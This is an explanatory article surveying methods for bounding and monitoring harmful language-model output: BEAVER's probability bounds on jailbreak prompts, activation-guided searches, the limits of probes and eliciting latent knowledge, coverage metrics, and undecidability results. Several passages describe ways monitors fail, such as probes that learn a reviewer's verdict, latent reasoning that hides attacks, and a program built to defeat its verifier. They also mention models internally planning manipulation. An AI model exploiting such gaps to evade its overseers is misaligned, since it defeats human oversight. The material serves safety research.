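The answers the oracle has classified as safe have a total probability of 0.63, and those it has classified as unsafe have a total of 0.10. The remaining 0.27 is unresolved, so the chance of a safe answer is between 0.63 and 0.90.

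Once an answer names the street, it fails whatever comes next. With an oracle of this kind, BEAVER can reject an opening before the answer is finished. It would count every answer that begins with "Elm" as unsafe without running the third forward pass, and the upper bound would fall to 0.80. The project's website, Beaver, describes an older version that worked only with such oracles. The latest version accepts any oracle that can check a finished answer, including one that requires a warning somewhere in the text, which may appear only after the opening.

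### How much of the tree a program has to explore

No program can explore the whole tree, so the developer sets a tolerance. BEAVER stops when no unresolved node has a probability above that tolerance, or after a fixed number of forward passes.

The tolerance limits the work because the probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above one in 1,000. With a tolerance of one in 1,000 and answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes, however large the vocabulary is. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that expands one node per forward pass can reach the same tolerance in fewer passes than expanding the most probable node first.

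However, a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a narrow range. If 900 unresolved nodes remain, each with a probability of 0.0003, their total probability is 0.27, the same gap as in the example.

BEAVER also saves memory by dropping very unlikely tokens. It adds their probability to the upper bound, as if every answer that continues from them were safe, so the bounds remain valid for the full model. Other researchers apply probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance that a random process ever reaches a given kind of state. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it to measure how reachable harmful output is. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps only the most probable tokens at each step and verifies the tree that remains. Its result describes a model restricted to those tokens, so it doesn't cover a harmful answer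 that begins with an excluded one.

### Tests on email addresses, insecure code and toxic language

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with a passage of jailbreak text. In the privacy task, the prompt listed five people's email addresses and asked for a sixth person's. An answer failed if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from a public collection of emails from the former energy company Enron, even if the address wasn't the one requested. In the code task, the model continued a program that broke off just before an insecure line, and a pattern-matching tool checked for known kinds of insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finished a sentence, and the answer failed if the classifier Detoxify scored any opening portion of it at 0.5 or higher for toxicity.

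The researchers called a prompt risky if the upper bound on the chance of a safe answer was below 90%, safe if the lower bound was above 90%, and open otherwise. The table shows total results for the five models, each given 300 prompts per task.

| Task | Longest answer | Average forward passes per prompt | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 19 | 768 | 641 | 91 |
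| Code security | 32 tokens | 1,139 | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 538 | 969 | 218 | 313 |

BEAVER settled 94% of the privacy prompts with very little work, because an email address is short and the models usually put most of their probability on a few candidates. It did not settle 46% of the code prompts. Because of the threshold, a prompt that BEAVER certifies as safe could still produce a failing answer almost one time in ten, which would be far too often if the failure were serious.

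The researchers compared BEAVER with a sampler that draws complete answers and adds the exact probability of each new one to the same two totals. The sampler's bounds are as valid as BEAVER's. BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the sampler did on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as often on code. On privacy, the two methods' verdicts were almost identical, though the sampler needed about 13 times as many forward passes.

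The large difference on toxicity probably comes from judging answers before they are complete. When an opening is toxic, BEAVER counts every answer that starts with it as unsafe, while the sampler counts only the one answer it drew. On the first 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, the average upper bound on the chance of a safe answer was 0.30 with BEAVER and 0.96 with the sampler.

This sampler is a weak baseline for a developer who doesn't need a proof. The 538 forward passes that BEAVER averages on toxicity could instead generate about 17 complete answers. If five of the 17 were toxic, a Clopper-Pearson interval would put the failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's advantage is that its result doesn't depend on which answers happen to be sampled.

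The 300 prompts in each task were a random sample from a set of several thousand, so the researchers could also estimate what share of the whole set is risky. According to the paper's introduction, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky, with 95% confidence. This holds for all five models on privacy, but the confidence intervals start as low as 27% on code and 14% on toxicity. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 of 300 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 281 for Gemma-3-12B. All 10,000 privacy prompts use variations of a single role-play text, with extra instructions inserted at random, so the privacy result can't be extended to other jailbreaks.

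### A search steered by activations

BEAVER explores the most probable answers first, so it is unlikely to find a harmful answer that the model gives once in a million attempts. Nazeri and colleagues designed a search that uses activations to decide where to look for such answers.

They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They average the activations of each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, which should give a direction that points towards harm. The search then scores each unfinished opening by multiplying its probability by a measure of how closely its activations follow that direction, with a bonus for short openings. It extends the highest-scoring opening with each of its most probable next tokens (10 or 20 in the experiments). If the oracle judges a new opening harmful, the search adds that opening's probability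 to a lower bound on the chance of harm and stops extending it. Half of the computing budget goes to this search. The other half goes to extending promising openings with the most probable next token until they become harmful or reach the maximum length.

The lower bound is valid even if the direction is wrong, because the direction affects only the order of the search. The model supplies the probability of each opening, and the oracle labels it harmful or not. A bad direction wastes the search budget and may leave the bound at zero, but it can't cause harmless answers to be counted as harmful, whereas a probe with a bad direction gives wrong verdicts. The method needs an oracle that, once it labels an opening harmful, also labels every continuation harmful.

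The experiments used three open models and a budget of 1,000 tokens for each setting, with answers of up to 128 tokens. The lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million. Random sampling with the same budget usually found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was usually zero. In one test, the search found that the model gave harmful answers after the token "IAA", which ordinary sampling would almost never have chosen. Several harmful answers opened with a warning that the act was illegal and then gave the forbidden information.

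The search did much worse than sampling when harm was common. In two tests at a temperature of 1.0, between 2.5% and 10% of the sampled answers were harmful, but the search's lower bounds were between about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁹. The search adds up the probabilities of particular wordings, each of which is very unlikely. For example, an opening of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 0.4 has a probability of about one in 100 million. The model may have thousands of other ways to say the same thing, and the search counts only those it reaches.

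A lower bound on harm can therefore show that a model is dangerous. One harmful answer with a known probability is enough to disprove a claim that the model can't give such answers. But a lower bound can never show that a model is safe, because it would be the same whether the unexplored part of the tree contained no further harm or a great deal of it. To prove that harm occurs less than once in a million answers, a program would have to show that answers making up more than 99.9999% of the probability are safe.

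Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using two models. The search certified 12 and 13 code prompts as risky on the two models respectively, compared with 19 and 18 for BEAVER. On toxicity, the search certified 6 and 20, compared with 8 and 47 for BEAVER. The comparison favours BEAVER because a prompt counted as risky only if more than 10% of its answers failed, and Nazeri and colleagues built the search for far rarer harm. It still shows that the search is a poor choice for common failures.

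### Probability scattered over many answers

BEAVER also counts safe answers, so in principle it can certify safety. In practice it often can't find enough of them, since a model may have many ways to phrase the same acceptable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this with two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They selected the chains that ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request and calculated bounds for the answers that could follow. BEAVER certified the answers as safe for 45 of 103 such chains from one model and only one of 301 from the other. Most of the other chains remained undecided because the refusal could be worded in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

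A finer tolerance helps, but the cost rises quickly. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per task.

| Tolerance | Forward passes, code | Open, code | Forward passes, toxicity | Open, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 219 | 176 | 82 | 118 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,161 | 143 | 561 | 103 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,126 | 99 | 4,068 | 95 |

Each tenfold reduction in tolerance required five to seven times as many forward passes. For toxicity, about 50 times as much work resolved only 23 of the 118 open prompts.

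The probability spreads more widely when the model has more plausible choices at each step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a branching factor, the effective number of choices for the next token. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2. The study compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that this training typically reduces the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

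Alignment training therefore makes short answers easier to bound, but bounding long ones remains infeasible. If the branching factor stayed at 1.2 throughout, a 32-token answer would have about 340 effective versions (1.2³²) and a 128-token answer about 14 billion. A typical version of the longer answer would have a probability of about one in 14 billion, far below any tolerance a developer could feasibly use.

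Developers can also reduce the scatter by changing how the sampling program picks tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues normally verify the model's full distribution at a temperature of 1. When they lowered the temperature to 0.7 and allowed only the most probable tokens, at most 20 at each step, the number of open prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9 on code and from 104 to 21 on toxicity. The number of risky code prompts barely changed (from 103 to 102), so the bounds became more precise without hiding much of that risk. If the program always picks the most probable token, each prompt has only one answer and no prompt stays open. In each case, the bounds apply only to the chosen sampling settings.

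Researchers face similar difficulties when looking for copied text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) bounds the probability that a model reproduces a passage from its training data almost word for word. The upper bounds were valid but often uninformative, because the branches the search dropped could have substantial probability even when the search found no near-copy. The study therefore used an upper bound only for passages where the search had found at least one.

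### One prompt, a short answer and one oracle

Each tree covers only one prompt. If a user changes one word, the probabilities may change throughout the tree, and the calculation has to start again. BEAVER took about four seconds per toxicity prompt when it worked on 32 at once, using one high-end Nvidia chip for most of the models and two for the largest. At that rate, checking one day's queries for a service that receives a billion a day would take more than 130 years of computing. The developer also needs the model's token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

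In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer support. Without knowing the prompt in advance, they bound the probability that an adversary can make the chatbot produce text outside its domain. The method is less suited to a general assistant, whose domain includes almost every subject.

The length limits in BEAVER's tests suit the tasks. Sixteen tokens are enough for any of the email addresses, and the insecure line of code usually comes first. For a chatbot that writes several paragraphs, a bound on the first 32 tokens would not cover anything harmful that came later.

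A reasoning model's chain of reasoning makes its output longer. Wadhwa and colleagues sample a chain, keep it fixed and calculate bounds for the short answer that follows, rather than bounding every chain. This gives a proof about the answer given that chain and a statistical estimate across chains. The choice of chain can change the result. For one of the two models, seven of ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Reading the chain isn't a reliable substitute for checking the answer, because six of that model's 103 decisions to refuse led to an answer distribution that BEAVER certified as risky.

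All of these bounds depend on the oracle. In an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Both counts are correct, because each threshold defines toxicity differently. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of forbidden words, one of which included the names of software tools that also have legitimate uses. An answer that mentioned one of these tools innocently would count as harmful and raise the lower bound.

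The probabilities can also vary slightly between runs because of the software that runs the model. This changed between three and six of the 300 verdicts when Wadhwa and colleagues ran the same test twice with the same settings. The proof is valid for the probabilities that BEAVER receives, so a prompt close to the 90% threshold can be labeled risky in one run and open in the next.

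## Do a model's representations capture every kind of harmful output?

BEAVER's bounds don't depend on how a model encodes harm, because the system uses only token probabilities and an oracle. Probes, latent adversarial training (LAT) and proofs about regions of activation space all assume that outputs that are harmful in the same way produce similar activations, so that a check on some members of a group applies to the rest. If a model encoded threats in verse very differently from threats in prose, a probe trained on prose threats would miss those in verse, and a region drawn around the activations for prose threats would exclude them.

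A probe on a model's representations can miss harm because the harm depends on facts the model never receives, or because the model doesn't encode the harm in a form that a simple probe can read. A probe may also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the harm. Even an accurate probe may read activations that have little influence on the output.

### Facts that never reach the model

A model computes its activations from the text it receives, but whether an answer is harmful can also depend on who reads it, what they already know and what they do with it. The same text produces the same activations whether it is harmful or harmless in a given case, so any method that relies on those activations must classify it the same way in both.

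Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same question about opening a jammed lock and get the same answer, and one of them is a burglar. A monitor that flags the exchange catches the burglar but raises 999 false alarms, and a monitor that doesn't flag it misses him. In general, if a share r of the uses of a text are harmful, a verdict based on the text alone has an error rate of at least r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller, no matter how good the probe is.

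A model can sometimes infer a missing fact from the wording. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The report doesn't include sunshine, so the system can only estimate it from the other measurements. Similarly, a model might guess a user's purpose from their wording, but the guess can be wrong because a careful burglar can write the same sentence as a locksmith.

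The same limit applies to outputs that become harmful in combination. If two accounts each obtain half of a plan, the activations from one conversation contain no information about the other conversation. Developers can supply some of the missing facts, for instance by giving a monitor all the conversations from linked accounts as one text. Other facts, such as what a reader decides to do a month later, don't exist when the model answers.

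### Properties without a single direction

A linear probe needs a property to have a consistent direction in the model's representations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found evidence that some concepts in Anthropic's Claude models have one. They calculated a direction for each token in the vocabulary, then swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while the model completed sentences about France's capital, language and continent. The same swap made the model give the answers for China each time.

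Across 16 kinds of sentence about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers differently, or may encode them in different directions from the words for them.

Harm is a much broader category than a country. Natarajan and colleagues separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly within most of their collections, but found no single direction that worked well across all of them. Toxic texts also produced widely dispersed activations in Kezins and colleagues' Llama classifier.

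Some properties have no direction at a given layer even though the model encodes everything needed to work them out. Suppose a layer encodes two facts about a statement. Let a be 1 if the basic claim is false and 0 if it is true, and let b be 1 if the statement denies the claim and 0 if it affirms it. "Paris is not in France" denies a true claim, so a is 0, b is 1 and the statement is false. In general, a statement is false when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. A linear probe that flags false statements by computing w₁a + w₂b + c would therefore need

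c < 0,  w₁ + c > 0,  w₂ + c > 0,  w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. No weights satisfy both inequalities, so no linear probe can detect falsehood from these two facts. A later layer might represent their combination as a separate direction, and a more complex probe could combine them if it had suitable training examples.

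Some researchers look for more precise directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A probe can then use the strengths of these directions instead of the raw activation, so a developer can more easily inspect what the probe relies on.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct ordinary activations accurately, so its dictionary may leave out rare concepts. Suppose omitting a concept adds 1 to the squared error of every activation that contains it. Omitting a concept found in one in 100 activations then adds 0.01 to the average error, while omitting one found in one in a million adds only 0.000001. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training will favour the common concept, even if the rare one indicates an attack.

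### Reading the truth or predicting the reviewer

A probe can fit its training data perfectly and still have learned the wrong property. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on situations that people understand well enough to label.

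Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it shows the diamond in place after a thief has taken it. The predictor may encode the tampering internally, but a person watching the video can't see it. "Latent" in the title refers to facts like this, which are hidden from the people asking the questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

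Two different reporters would fit the training data. One is a direct translator, which reports what the predictor encodes about the diamond, and the other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond in place | Safe | Safe |
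| A thief takes it in full view | The theft | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief tampers with the camera and takes it | The diamond in place | Stolen | Safe |

People label the first two situations correctly, so both reporters score perfectly on them. If the tampering case appeared in training, people would label the diamond "safe", and training would favour the human simulator.

A probe for insecure code, trained on reviewers' labels, could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the code has a weakness and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 2 if a reviewer would find a weakness and −2 if not, so the model encodes the reviewer's conclusion more strongly than the truth. The reviewers are always right in the training data, so every activation there is either (1, 2) or (−1, −2).

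Many probes separate these two activations perfectly. Standard training methods tend to favour small weights, and the smallest weights that give scores of 1 and −1 are (0.2, 0.4). A weakness that a reviewer would miss has the activation (1, −2), which scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The probe therefore passes the code, even though the model encodes the weakness.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two entries would still agree. Developers could try to extend the range of cases that people can judge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), a later study, mentions proposals to give human graders AI assistants or have AI systems debate in front of a human judge, but it looks instead for patterns in activations that robustly point to the truth. Better grading would catch more weaknesses, but Friedl and colleagues think developers will probably never be able to observe every fact they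 want to ask about.

ARC's *ELK prize results* describes another family of proposals, which reward a reporter for giving different answers in two worlds where the camera shows the same thing. A human simulator gives the same answer in both because it relies only on the video. But a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to an irrelevant hidden difference, such as the thief's height, without reporting the theft.

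Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict can earn the same reward, and behaviour alone then provides no basis for choosing between them. The theorem doesn't imply that such training always fails, and the paper also identifies circumstances in which correct feedback gives a system an incentive to answer honestly.

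The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internals. A probe uses the internals of the model it monitors, but developers usually choose the probe by how well its verdicts match their labels, so the same problem arises when they train the probe.

### Readable activations with little influence

Even if a probe detects the right property, the activations it reads may have little effect on the output. An attack or further training could then change the output without changing what the probe reads.

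*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports clear examples in models that reason without writing words. These models compute a short series of activations, often around ten, before answering. The researchers attacked text models by putting a few misleading tokens in front of a maths problem, and image models by making tiny changes to a picture. They then gave each model the original question but replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had produced under attack. If the reasoning determined the answer, accuracy should have fallen. For comparison, they did the same with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning.

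| Model | Form of reasoning | Correct with original reasoning | Correct with reasoning from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Written text | 71% | 35% |
| CODI | Activations, maths problems | 56% | 33% |
| CoLaR | Activations, maths problems | 27% | 1% |
| RoT | Activations, maths problems | 24% | 24% |
| LVR | Activations, questions about images | 72% | 72% |
| Monet | Activations, questions about images | 70% | 70% |
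| SkiLa | Activations, questions about images | 73% | 73% |

CoLaR's answers depended heavily on its reasoning activations, but the answers of RoT and the three image models hardly depended on theirs. Replacing the image models' reasoning with zeros reduced accuracy by at most about eight percentage points across three sets of questions.

These activations also barely changed when an attack changed the answer. Attacks reduced Monet's accuracy on the questions in the table from 70% to 3%, but the cosine similarity between its reasoning activations before and after the attack was 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. A monitor that read only these activations would have had very little evidence of the attack.

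Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that the image models' answers are set before the reasoning begins. They describe their analysis as diagnostic, and establishing the mechanism would require more detailed interventions. All three image models were built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, so other models may behave differently.

Gurnee and colleagues examined the same question in much larger models that produce ordinary text. They first measured how a small change to an activation affects the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. If J is the table of these average effects, and U is the table the model uses to turn a final activation into token scores, then an activation h gets the scores

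token scores ≈ U × J × h

leaving out a rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens name the concepts that the activation tends to make the model mention, either immediately or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. They found that about 25 token directions at most are meaningfully active at once, and they call the part of activation space that such small combinations can reach the J-space.

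In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" was about equally readable in the model's representations during all these tasks, but it influenced only the answers to the direct questions about the language and its authors.

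Information can also influence behaviour without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top tokens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

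The J-space typically accounts for only 6–7% of the variance in how a model represents a concept, but it has a large influence on what the model reports. In one test, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category and name it. When they substituted a different concept by changing only the J-space part, that concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed the rest instead.

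These results are encouraging for monitors that look for deliberate planning. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output didn't mention them. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. However, the experiments don't establish that every harmful output depends on the J-space. A model might write insecure code as automatically as it breaks lines, and the lens would then show no sign of it. The basic lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name.

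### Coverage of known concepts

Developers might hope to measure how many harmful concepts their tests reach inside the model. Older measures of coverage count which individual numbers in the activations pass a threshold, so almost any unusual text can raise the score. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose to count only directions related to harm. Their method has three stages:

1. It runs the model on 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and finds the 64 directions along which their activations vary most. It does this at four middle layers and averages the resulting scores.
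2. It measures how strongly each test prompt activates each direction. For direction vⱼ and a prompt with activation h, the strength is vⱼ · (h − μ), where μ is the average activation of the calibration set.
3. It calculates six coverage scores. Three treat the directions separately and include, for example, the share of directions that at least one test prompt activates strongly. The other three look at combinations, such as the share of all pairs of directions that some prompt activates together.

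Wei and colleagues tested the method on three open models with about 7 billion parameters, using two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows how much the average coverage score rose when they added different kinds of prompt to a test suite.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Older measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Older measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
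| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rephrased versions of existing prompts | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The older measures rose most for harmless prompts, which are useless for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. RACC's scores hardly rose for harmless prompts and rose most for successful jailbreaks. RACC's scores were also higher for more varied test suites. With 100 prompts in each, a suite that covered ten categories of harm scored 52% higher than one that covered two.

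This makes RACC useful for choosing tests. Wei and colleagues started with a pool in which half the prompts were harmless or rephrased, and used RACC to select the batches that added the most coverage. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts in the first half of the selection were valid, compared with 25% when they used the older measures. However, a high score shows only that the prompts are varied, and the model may have failed many of them.

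The 64 directions also seem to reflect subject matter as much as harm. In one model, the prompt that added most to the score for pairs was a harmless-sounding question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once, and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs, or about 14%. A request to create a dangerous virus fell in the lowest band of strength for all 64 directions.

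RACC's calibration set determines which concepts count towards its score. Wei and colleagues built calibration sets from two of ORBench's ten categories, then scored test suites that also covered two each. Suites with one different category scored 10% lower than a suite from the same two categories, and suites with two different categories scored 25% lower. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. It also means that tests of a harm missing from the calibration set raise the score less than further tests of harms already in it.

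A coverage score is the fraction of the directions found in calibration that a test suite activates. A suite that activates all 64 therefore gets a full score, however many other harmful concepts the model has. Target-free LAT's measure of variety has a similar limitation.

Developers can get some evidence of whether a monitor will detect unfamiliar harms by leaving a known category of harm out of its training data and then testing the monitor on that category. But they can only do this with categories they have already thought of, and the model may represent other harms quite differently.

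## Could any method cover all the outputs of a powerful system?

Testing a monitor on one unfamiliar category of harm can't show how well it would work on all the others. A guarantee covering every output would remove that uncertainty, but computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no single procedure can give such guarantees for all programs. Whether a developer can get a guarantee for a particular AI system depends on how much the system can read, write and remember, and on how much computation the developer has available.

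### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, meaning one that depends only on what the program outputs for each input. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do. "Never gives instructions for violence" is a behavioural property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which an algorithm can check by counting.

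Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the idea with an AI program designed to defeat its verifier. Suppose a verifier could examine any program and always decide correctly whether all its outputs are safe. Someone could then write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and works like this:

1. It runs the verifier on its own code.
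2. If the verdict is "safe", it produces a harmful output.
3. If the verdict is "unsafe", it produces only harmless outputs.

Both verdicts would be wrong, so no such verifier can exist. The argument is a version of Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops can be proved harmless. A verifier may also leave hard cases undecided. A developer who deploys only programs the verifier has proved safe will reject some safe programs but never deploy an unsafe one. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from components with proven properties instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards.

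### A fixed model has finitely many inputs

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory that accept inputs of any length. A language model with fixed weights accepts a limited number of tokens, and the software that runs it cuts off answers at a maximum length. If the model always picks the most probable token, a developer could in principle run it on every prompt and give each answer to the oracle. This procedure always finishes if the oracle always returns a verdict, so the question is decidable.

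Checking every prompt would take far too long, however. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered all the seven-token prompts but less than 0.01% of the eight-token ones.

### Tools, memory and long operation

In an AI agent, a model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. If the agent can also save files without limit, the model acts as the fixed instructions of a Turing machine, the abstract computer in Turing's proof, and the files act as its unlimited memory.

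For example, a user might ask an agent to run a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and to send an email if the program finds one. Predicting whether the agent will ever send the email would settle Goldbach's conjecture, a number theory problem from 1742. Checking each action separately wouldn't help, because they are all harmless and easy to understand.

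Real agents have limited memory, so the number of states they can be in is finite. But each extra bit of memory doubles that number, and one megabit allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a check has to cover something closer to 2⁸⁰ possibilities, which would take two weeks at a billion billion possibilities per second.

### Systems built to halt

Their main proposal is that every AI system should be guaranteed to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. The software behind a chatbot already guarantees this for a single answer, but running the model in an agent's loop removes the guarantee. Some methods for improving a model's reasoning also deliberately make the reasoning longer, for instance by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop.

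One remedy is a counter that ends the whole agent's run after a fixed number of steps. Another is to give the system a goal that makes continuing unattractive:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time t until it exceeds every possible reward. If no reward exceeds 100 and the penalty after t hours is eᵗ, working for longer than about 4.6 hours makes the total negative. The counter is more dependable because it is outside the trained model and stops the model even if it doesn't pursue the goal its developers wrote down, as Hubinger warned might happen.

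Halting alone doesn't make every question about a system decidable. For example, a program that checks whether a given number is even, greater than 2 and not the sum of two primes stops on every input, but deciding whether it will ever find such a number would again settle Goldbach's conjecture. Developers therefore have to limit the length of the input too, as Melo and colleagues do in their worked case. A limit on each run also achieves little if someone keeps restarting the agent with the files it left behind. Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes it possible in principle to decide whether a system is aligned, but doesn't guarantee that it is.

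Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that their solution works only for one fixed system at a time. An advanced system might rewrite its own code, and he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

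That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because a proof may still exist for a particular system. Suppose a system can rewrite everything except a filter that all its outputs must pass through. Any property the filter enforces will hold for the outputs of every later version. Developers could also verify each new version before they let it run. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of unrestricted self-modification, timely verification or an exact guarantee, but developers may be willing to make them.

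### Why exact verification is hard even for small networks

A verifier can check many inputs at once. In a network built from ReLUs, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For any one combination of these behaviors across the ReLUs, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard methods can quickly check all the inputs that produce that combination. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

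No known algorithm can skip enough of these combinations to always be fast at finding a failure or showing that there isn't one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a proposed failure by running the network on it, but most computer scientists believe that no method for solving the whole problem is always fast.

The proof turns a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false statements can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check the condition "x₁, x₂ or x₃ is true":

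y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃))

If all three are 0, y is 0. If one or more are 1, y is 1. A network can compute such a value for each of n conditions and add them up, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach n would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. (The full proof adds a few ReLUs to rule out inputs between 0 and 1.)

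The result describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, considers the two cases for a ReLU separately only when it has to. They applied it to 45 experimental networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved that the advice will always be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Larger regions took much longer to verify. For one input, proving that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice took six seconds, while proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

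Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can detect every hidden behaviour in a model or filter out every harmful exchange.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them. Three settled all 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks, in each case by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The table shows the best result on four of the competition's question sets.

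| Task of the network | Parameters | Numbers in the input that can vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Running database and video-streaming systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

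The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers settled every question about the database and streaming networks, which have few inputs, but not all those about image classifiers a tenth of the size. The best verifier settled 38 of 60 image questions that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty.

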